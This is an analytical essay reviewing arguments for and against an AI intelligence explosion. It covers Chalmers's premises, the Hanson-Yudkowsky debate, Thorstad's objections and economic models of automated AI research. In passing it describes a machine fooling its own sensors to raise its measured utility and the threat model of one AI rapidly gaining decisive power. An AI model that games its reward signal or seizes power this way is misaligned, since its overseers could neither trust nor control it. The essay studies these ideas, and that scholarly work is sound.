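This seems to contradict Omohundro, who expected machines to protect their measures of success from corruption, but the outcome depends on what the machine values. A machine whose utility depends on what its sensors report gains utility by fooling them, while a machine whose utility depends on how many paperclips exist only becomes worse at producing them. Hibbard worked on machines of the second kind, which build a model of the world from their observations and calculate utility from the model. A delusion box is useless to them because it makes the model less accurate. The machine still has to learn a correct model, and somebody has to specify which feature of it counts as a paperclip, or as human happiness.

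### Shanahan's contented machine

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, suggested a stranger reason for stopping. He argued that human thinking has a built-in flaw, the belief that the self is sharply divided from the world. Anyone who can distinguish how things seem from how they are can wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything except their own thinking is an illusion. Shanahan calls people who take this thought seriously "reflective", and thinks it leads them into problems about consciousness and survival that they cannot solve, because the problems rest on that mistaken belief.

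A "post-reflective" mind would have gone through these problems and stopped being troubled by them. Shanahan finds hints of this condition in the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein and in Zen Buddhism, where *satori* means awakening. It is extremely hard for people to reach because evolution shaped their brains to protect an individual body. It might be easier for AIs that regularly split into several minds and merged again, since they would have little need for the idea of one continuous self.

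Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective mind to want to modify itself or create successors. If every AI far enough beyond human thinking were post-reflective, progress would stop after one step past human intelligence. The explosion would be "capped" by what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, an obstacle that comes from the machines' desires rather than their abilities.

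He allowed that a machine might become vastly more intelligent before it reached the post-reflective condition, and that powerful, destructive AIs might never reach it. He said he wanted to widen the range of minds that people considered, not to make a prediction. His argument also requires that there be only one path to highly sophisticated thought, which he thought plausible but did not establish.

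Omohundro's reasoning raises a further difficulty because it applies even to a machine that does not care about itself. A machine that wants to cure malaria has a reason to build a better successor even if it is indifferent to its own survival, and that indifference might make it more willing to hand over the work. To halt the loop, Shanahan's awakening would have to remove the machine's wish to change anything in the world that a cleverer machine could change faster.

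## How did later philosophers and computer scientists judge the argument?

In about 2006, philosophers and computer scientists began to examine self-improvement at greater length than earlier mailing-list discussions had. Most accepted that machines could improve themselves to some degree, but they disagreed about whether the gains would last and whether a single project could keep them from spreading to others.

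### Is there a level above which learning has no ceiling?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought Kurzweil was too cautious about AI. In The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he wrote that programs could already be experts in any well-defined field, and that the breakthroughs that would let them learn for themselves "could happen easily in the next decade". He worried that companies would hand decisions to software because it made more money than their managers did, without giving it human values.

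Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, took up an objection popular among AI researchers. For decades they had watched learning programs stop improving, and they called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed that many programs had a ceiling but asked whether every possible program must have one. He used "universality" to mean a level of ability at which a program could keep improving itself indefinitely.

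He gave three arguments against universality:

- **Animals.** Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work at it. People also learn fastest in childhood and then level off.
- **Experience.** Programs that learned for themselves could not learn outside a predefined area, and more general programs needed people to program in whatever they "learned". AM and EURISKO came closest to the goal, and both stopped.
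- **Inductive bias.** Any set of observations fits many different patterns, so a learner has to favour some patterns over others. A strong preference makes learning fast where it suits the subject and leads the learner astray elsewhere. A learner fast enough to be useful must therefore have a limited range.

Hall countered that evolution faces the same problem as AM. It builds on its earlier results, and each new structure increases the number of possibilities to search. By that reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, some technique must keep the search manageable, and programmers might be able to copy it.

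Hall found the argument from science most persuasive. A single scientist can get stuck in one way of thinking and eventually dies, but the scientific community replaces its assumptions from time to time, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. He concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it.

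This partly answers Finney's worry about local optima that nobody can see. Individuals often have the wrong bias for a problem, but a community can try many biases until somebody has one that fits. Hall also kept More's distinction between a fast mind and a better one. He suspected that the average person falls just short of universality, and that a very fast AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done" while one with an IQ of 140 might take off. He expected a slower takeoff than Vinge did because he thought self-improvement would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

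Even if Hall is right that a learner's ability has no ceiling, each doubling could take longer than the last, so progress could be slow. Hall wrote that science and technology had improved exponentially, but the number of scientists also grew, so the trend does not show what a community of fixed size would achieve. He expected a delay partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That reason has since weakened, because programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well.

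### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement. The two now argued mainly about where an explosion would happen. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through the economy.

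Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools especially good at improving one another. It plans to use them only on themselves, in private, until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

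Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He understood in detail what such tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, but Hanson thought conditions for an UberTool could hardly have been better. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools did not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

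Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective. The tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He was repeating his 1998 objection that growth is social and big, easy improvements are rare, now with a historical case to support it. He also listed conditions that help a leader pull far ahead of its rivals, such as when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks of information narrow the lead, because rivals can copy the leader. Hanson thought leaks had kept the gains from farming and industry more evenly spread than those from earlier breakthroughs, and he expected this to continue.

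Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers write and share documents but did not improve their brains, just as faster computers had not changed the minds of Intel's chip designers.

Suppose a team makes 1 per cent of the improvements it relies on and gets the rest from outside. If it doubles its own productivity, the total flow of improvements rises by only 1 per cent. If a machine that makes all its own improvements doubles its productivity, the total flow doubles. Engelbart's team was much closer to the first case, so its failure is good evidence about teams of people with better tools but weak evidence about a machine that makes all its own improvements.

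Hanson's point about small insights still applies to such a machine, because it would have to replace the whole community that supplies them. So far, self-rewriting programs have relied heavily on outsiders. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, ran on language models that other organisations had trained. According to Yampolskiy, Hall later suggested that even a capable AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself directly, since it could not compete with a company such as Intel.

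### The argument in numbered premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, thought that academics had wrongly neglected the singularity. He wanted to set out the argument so clearly that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

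1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers was therefore claiming much less than Vinge or Yudkowsky had.

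He gave two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise requires a method of creating intelligence that people can extend. Almost every program can be improved, so a programmed or trained AI would probably qualify. Human reproduction would not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain, Kurzweil's preferred route, has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought that copied brains would still help researchers find a method they could extend.

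The third premise is Good's argument with the missing step added. Chalmers imagined a series of machines, each building a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed ratio. The series continues only if the **proportionality thesis** holds, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers used a hundredfold increase as an example of superintelligence. But he also described a series in which the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation. All the generations together would then add only about 21 per cent.

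Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He argued that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design, since Alan Turing helped to create the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objected that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The thesis requires design ability to rise with intelligence, and these cases suggest that it doesn't always do so. Both objections are sound, and they leave the thesis possible but unsupported.

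Chalmers also wanted an argument that would hold even if there were no such thing as general intelligence. It needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps a machine create successors with more of the same ability. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, increase with it, they will grow rapidly too. This answers Finney's question of what each machine is supposed to be better at. But the difficulty over units remains, because, as Chalmers recognised, an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

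David Chalmers sorted the obstacles that could prevent an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation, situational and motivational ones. Most had appeared in the earlier debate.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong | Who raised a similar doubt earlier | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: upper limit | People are already near the highest possible intelligence | Good | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached the limit |
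| Structural: no takeoff | People cannot build anything cleverer than themselves | Finney | People can probably copy brains and then improve them |
| Structural: diminishing returns | Each gain is smaller than the last | Hanson, Finney | Small gains in ability may lead to large breakthroughs |
| Structural: local optimum | No small change helps | Finney, Gingell | A designer can leap to a very different design |
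| Correlation | Machines get better at programming but not at much else | Finney | Better designers can probably design machines with other abilities |
| Situational | A disaster or a shortage of resources intervenes | More | Energy will probably last for many generations of machine |
| Motivational | People or machines choose to stop | Good, More | This is the most likely obstacle, but far from certain |

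Chalmers discussed deliberate efforts to prevent AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would probably not block AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that another country built it first.

The leap to a distant design is his weakest answer. It assumes that the designer can tell which distant design would be better, but Finney argued that a mind may be unable to see anything better than what it has. Chalmers replied that there are so many possible designs, and so many paths between them, that a designer is unlikely to get stuck permanently. He also thought that even with diminishing returns, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

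The Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each step has to be at least a certain size. This keeps the argument valid, but, as he acknowledged, people can still dispute whether steps of that size will continue. He was disappointed that none of the responses concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

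Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because average IQ scores were already rising by three points a decade and intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. In 1998 he had used the same rise to show that self-improvement can be steady. Chalmers replied that this rate adds only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse.

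He also described a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept it. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. The second limit may not apply to an AI, because it can change its own hardware and code, but the argument for AI still needs something like the proportionality thesis.

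### How large are the returns on reinvested thinking?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the same problem as one of investment. An AI can apply its thinking to making itself bigger, faster or better designed, and then use the improved mind for more thinking. Yudkowsky called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether each round would produce enough to support a larger one.

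He introduced the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron in the uranium pile produces is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

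The pile's reaction grew so slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes. For an AI, a software rewrite might be a short round and a new chip factory a long one. Yudkowsky stressed that he was using the pile only as a simple example, not as evidence about minds.

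He described three positions in the debate:

- **Fizzle, with k below 1.** Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further gain, and the easy improvements soon run out.
- **Combustion, with k slightly above 1.** AIs join an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth gradually speeds up. No single AI contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
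- **Explosion, with k well above 1 and short rounds.** One AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware, and uses its new ability to invent still better technology before anyone else catches up.

The stagnation depends on logarithmic returns. Suppose that 1,000 units of work yield three units of improvement, because the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 is 3. If the AI adds these to its original effort, it has 1,003 units, which yield about 3.001, so reinvestment gains it almost nothing, however many rounds it completes.

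Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion starts from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Since the process of natural selection stayed much the same, the difficulty of building better brains cannot have risen very steeply. This responds to Hanson's objection better than anything Yudkowsky wrote in 1998, because it offers evidence about how quickly the problems get harder. But the evidence only covers brains up to human level, and Yudkowsky called this summary of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

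His claims had also become more modest. In 1998 he had said that any reasonable function gives a curve that is either flat or sharp. He now treated moderate growth as a serious possibility and called the size of the returns an open problem. He asked people on every side to write down the curve they believed in and state which past observations would prove it wrong. He no longer relied on a trend in hardware, but he still thought an AI's ability to change its own mind set it apart from every earlier source of growth.

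### Limits, errors and self-understanding

Computer science and physics give other reasons why the returns might fall. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that the speed of light and the available matter and energy limit any computer. Some problems also leave no room for improvement, either because programs already solve them perfectly, as in checkers, or because they have no general solution. But he accepted that present systems are probably very far below these limits, so a process that stopped at them could still look like an explosion to the people watching it.

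Accumulating errors could cause trouble much sooner. A bug that does no immediate harm is hard to detect, so a program may pass it on to its successors, as animals pass on mutations. Later bugs can combine with it until the program breaks or starts to misjudge its own improvements. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of adding a serious hidden bug, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent after 100 rewrites and 95 per cent after 300. A program that keeps its old versions and tests new ones independently can repair many of these bugs. But a bug in the test itself is much harder to catch, and this kind of lock-in threatens any self-improving program.

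Yampolskiy also developed Finney's worry about complexity. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a self-improving program may be in the same position. As it gets more complex, it might need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, and so lose the self-understanding it had at the start. He called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

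Yudkowsky's answer to Finney, that a mind can work on one section at a time, applies here too. When a commentator raised a similar objection, Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence without anyone fully understanding it. Developers have since made neural networks far more capable while knowing little about how they work inside, so complete self-understanding is evidently not necessary for every kind of improvement.

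The computer scientist Matt Mahoney showed mathematically that the complexity of a self-rewriting program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rewrites. This is because anyone with the first version can reproduce the millionth by running it and counting to a million, and writing down that number takes only about 20 binary digits. The result seems to show that self-improvement adds almost no knowledge, but a program can gain ability without becoming more complex in this sense. The rules of chess are short, for example, and a program can become superhuman by working out their consequences. The result also does not cover programs that take in new information from outside by performing experiments.

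Yampolskiy tried an even more general proof. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then modifies itself and solves it. He argued that the modification was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. He confused what a program can do now with what it can become able to do, as if a student who could learn to solve an equation by next week could already solve it today.

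### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, set aside most of these doubts. He granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He disputed only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond that of people. He argued that this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

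Fast growth often doesn't last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

Thorstad next made an argument that Hanson had made in 1998, but with better data. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 only because companies devoted far more labour and money to it, and research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

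The last figure also settles part of the 1998 exchange about Moore's law, in which nobody had data on research effort. It supports Hanson's view that the design problems got harder. But it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more work than the one before. In the growth equation behind Yudkowsky's 1996 sequence, progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

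The same calculation applies to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom assumes that chip performance had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and derives a model in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad rightly objected that the effort had not been constant. But correcting for this lowers the exponent p only from 2 to about 1.8, and any value above 1 still gives infinite growth in a finite time.

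Both calculations assume that machines do all the research and that their ability rises in proportion to the power of their chips. Thorstad's case depends heavily on rejecting the second assumption. He cited a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. The survey's finding is close to Murphy's Counterpoint, the law that Vinge invented for his imaginary analyst.

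Whether a gain is "linear" depends on the scale, though. A linear rise in a player's Elo rating, for example, means exponential growth in their odds against a fixed opponent. None of the measures from the five fields shows how fast a machine can do AI research, which is what matters for the loop. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. One candidate is the length of the tasks a system can complete. A program that goes from one-minute tasks to hour-long and then week-long ones has improved greatly on this scale, even if its test scores have risen linearly.

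His argument about bottlenecks extends More's point about slow experiments to every part of the process, since any step that a machine cannot speed up limits the speed of the whole. Yudkowsky had anticipated this in 2013, when he noted that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium slowed by a control rod, looks for a way round an obstacle. It might find a method that skips the slow step, but it would have to do so repeatedly, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next.

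Thorstad allowed that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, so his arguments are compatible with a tenfold speed-up in research. Such a speed-up would be closer to More's Surge than to Good's explosion, but it would still change the world a great deal. His arguments are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude.

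Thorstad also changed the wording of his conclusion. In the abstract of a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", while in the published article he calls them "undersupported". The second description fits the evidence better. The evidence shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not prove their case, but the figures for chips do not show that they were wrong. Yet Thorstad still writes in the published article that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is more than his arguments establish.

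Thorstad thought doubts about the singularity hypothesis should also weaken the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, because that argument relies on one machine gaining power very quickly. Anyone who drops the hypothesis has to explain how slower and less powerful machines could do the same damage.

### What happened to the predicted dates?

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Yudkowsky calculated in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and that year also passed without one. By 2010 he had marked the essay containing this calculation "obsolete", and Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the date or the reasoning from hardware trends. Chalmers thought software was the main bottleneck, so he did not trust forecasts based on faster chips. He said he would be surprised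 to see human-level AI within three decades (before 2040), but thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

These failed predictions are little evidence of whether self-improvement would run away. Dating the singularity requires guessing both when people will build the first sufficiently capable machine and what that machine will do next. Good and Yudkowsky were wrong about the first, so their guesses about the second could not be tested. Chalmers's premises treat these questions separately, so someone can reject every published date and still accept his third premise.

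Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left. It may be hard to agree on whether he was right, because he also counted people working so closely with computers that the two together are superhumanly intelligent. A scientist who does most of her work with an AI system might already qualify, depending on how close the partnership has to be.

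## Does AI now speed up its own development enough to sustain the loop?

In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle whether design problems would get harder faster than a machine got better at solving them, partly because they had no unit for the machine's ability. Economists now address part of the question by measuring software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing. If this year's methods train an equally capable model with a third of the computing last year's needed, efficiency has tripled.

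### Two exponents

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for research in general:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for improvements getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate to 71 per cent of its previous value if effort stays the same.

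With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, growth therefore always slows. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises only if λ exceeds β. In the simple growth equation that covers Yudkowsky's 1996 sequence, the exponent p is then 1 + λ − β.

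The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times | 3.2 years | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so even the slowing case brings enormous change within a working lifetime.

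λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. This ratio, λ/β, is called the returns to research, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if it is above 1. When efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily, we can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

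Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above zero, but not that it is larger than λ. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise notes that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last.

### What past software progress suggests

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that if AI systems took over all AI research, software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion, without new computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that Eth and Davidson's estimates, like earlier ones, show progress slowing if research effort stays constant. It is less clear whether progress would speed up once AI supplied the effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks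 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a related set of estimates and find acceleration possible, but call the evidence imperfect and mixed.

All such estimates come from a period when people did the research and their computers kept getting more powerful. Some of the improvements economists credit to better software may have depended on larger experiments. If so, the returns to research on a fixed stock of computers would be lower than estimated.

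Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), treat the initial speed-up from automating research separately from the returns that follow. A loop that slows from the start can still transform the field if the initial speed-up is large enough. If automation makes research ten times as fast on the first day in the table's slowing case, the first doubling takes 18 days instead of six months. Each later doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so the pace falls back to its pre-automation level after about two years. By then software is roughly 2,000 times as efficient, compared with 16 times at the old pace.

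### Can more thinking replace computing power?

The model so far includes only thinking. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and More's objection about slow experiments applies if better thinking cannot replace them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, researchers short of computing power might choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. If σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress, much as extra cooks stop helping in a kitchen with one oven.

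Whitfill and Wu show that with σ above 1, acceleration requires only that λ exceed β. With σ below 1 and a fixed stock of computers, acceleration would require a negative β, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were the case, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so the estimate could be based on how readily the companies replaced researchers with computing. In one version of the model, σ is 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of computing, companies used about six times as much computing per employee.

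The other version counts experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model used to estimate σ doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

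The data are too thin to choose between these opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

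The research group Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the definitions differ. Whitfill and Wu's other estimate is also fragile. When they adjusted how they calculated computing prices, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

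Human labour could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models technology that lets each unit of computing do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As with More's slow experiments, the part that AI can't speed up sets a limit. If people still do a tenth of the work, a project can go at most ten times as fast, and if they do a twentieth, at most twenty times. Efficiency gains therefore help less and less unless AI also learns to do what people still do. The paper leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it does not resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

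### How short can a round get?

The philosopher Toby Ord questions the equation in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the equation, every tiny gain contributes to the next one immediately, but real improvements come in rounds, because an AI that helps design a better model can't benefit from the design until somebody has trained the model. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

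Suppose each round raises ability from A to A + A². Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, about 3.3 million. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity by the end of the first round. When growth happens in rounds, ability can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds get shorter.

The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Yudkowsky's sequence of two years, one year and six months meets this condition. In 1999 he asked the Extropians list whether he was the first to propose it. He was not, as Ord found the same sequence in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If every round takes at least a week, for example, ability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

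Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can get arbitrarily short. An AI might rewrite the ordinary software around a language model in seconds, but developing better training methods takes months and developing new chipmaking technology takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, as when coding agents rewrote their own tools. Ord expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the language model stays the same.

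In the scenario Ord considers plausible, progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI takes over and the rounds of improvement get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster but steady exponential. Eventually ability approaches some ceiling, possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

Hardly anyone expected a literal infinity, so ruling it out changes few forecasts, but Ord's analysis is more useful for interpreting measurements. A rising growth rate does not show that intelligence is heading for infinity. If some measure of it grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, that pattern could continue for ever and the measure would still be finite at every date. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how the process behaves at levels that no machine has reached,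 so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. Ord adds that progress could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve, if AI packed ten years of human research into each year.

He also urges caution about task length, which might otherwise meet Thorstad's demand for a measure that rises exponentially. METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would take. A system that made fewer and fewer errors could in principle reach the point of working indefinitely without one. Its task length would then be infinite, but its success rate on those kinds of task would only have risen to 100 per cent, and it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

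### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress in AI, with no growth in staff or computing. Their calculation goes round the loop in three steps:

1. **Research makes software more efficient.** They take both efficiency and research effort to have tripled every year, which puts the returns to research at 1.
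2. **Efficient software makes AI more capable.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
3. **Capable AI adds to research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence on how much.

Since the returns are 1, research effort has to triple for efficiency to keep tripling at the same pace. If AI is to supply all of that growth, the seven extra points must triple effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to raise effort by at least 15 per cent.

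For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time the evidence for any gain was inconclusive, and one METR study found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points requires productivity to rise by 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

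They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the answer depends heavily on the first step. Their listed estimates of annual growth in software efficiency include 2.5-fold for one stage of training at the largest scale and tenfold for the whole process. Using these in their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following results.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point | Is 9 per cent enough? |
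|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 per cent | No |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 per cent | No |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 per cent | No |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 per cent | Yes |

The highest published estimate would reverse the conclusion. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would lower the returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues could not properly account for this because no company publishes its spending on each kind of research input.

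The fourfold gain is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would give 2 to 4 per cent a point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because engineering is only part of it.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose that the first ten points raised researchers' productivity to 1.5 times its starting level and the next six raised it to four times that level. The average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but the last six points would have added about 18 per cent each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has in fact been rising, so their result is less reliable as a forecast for the next year or two than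 as a description of the past year or two.

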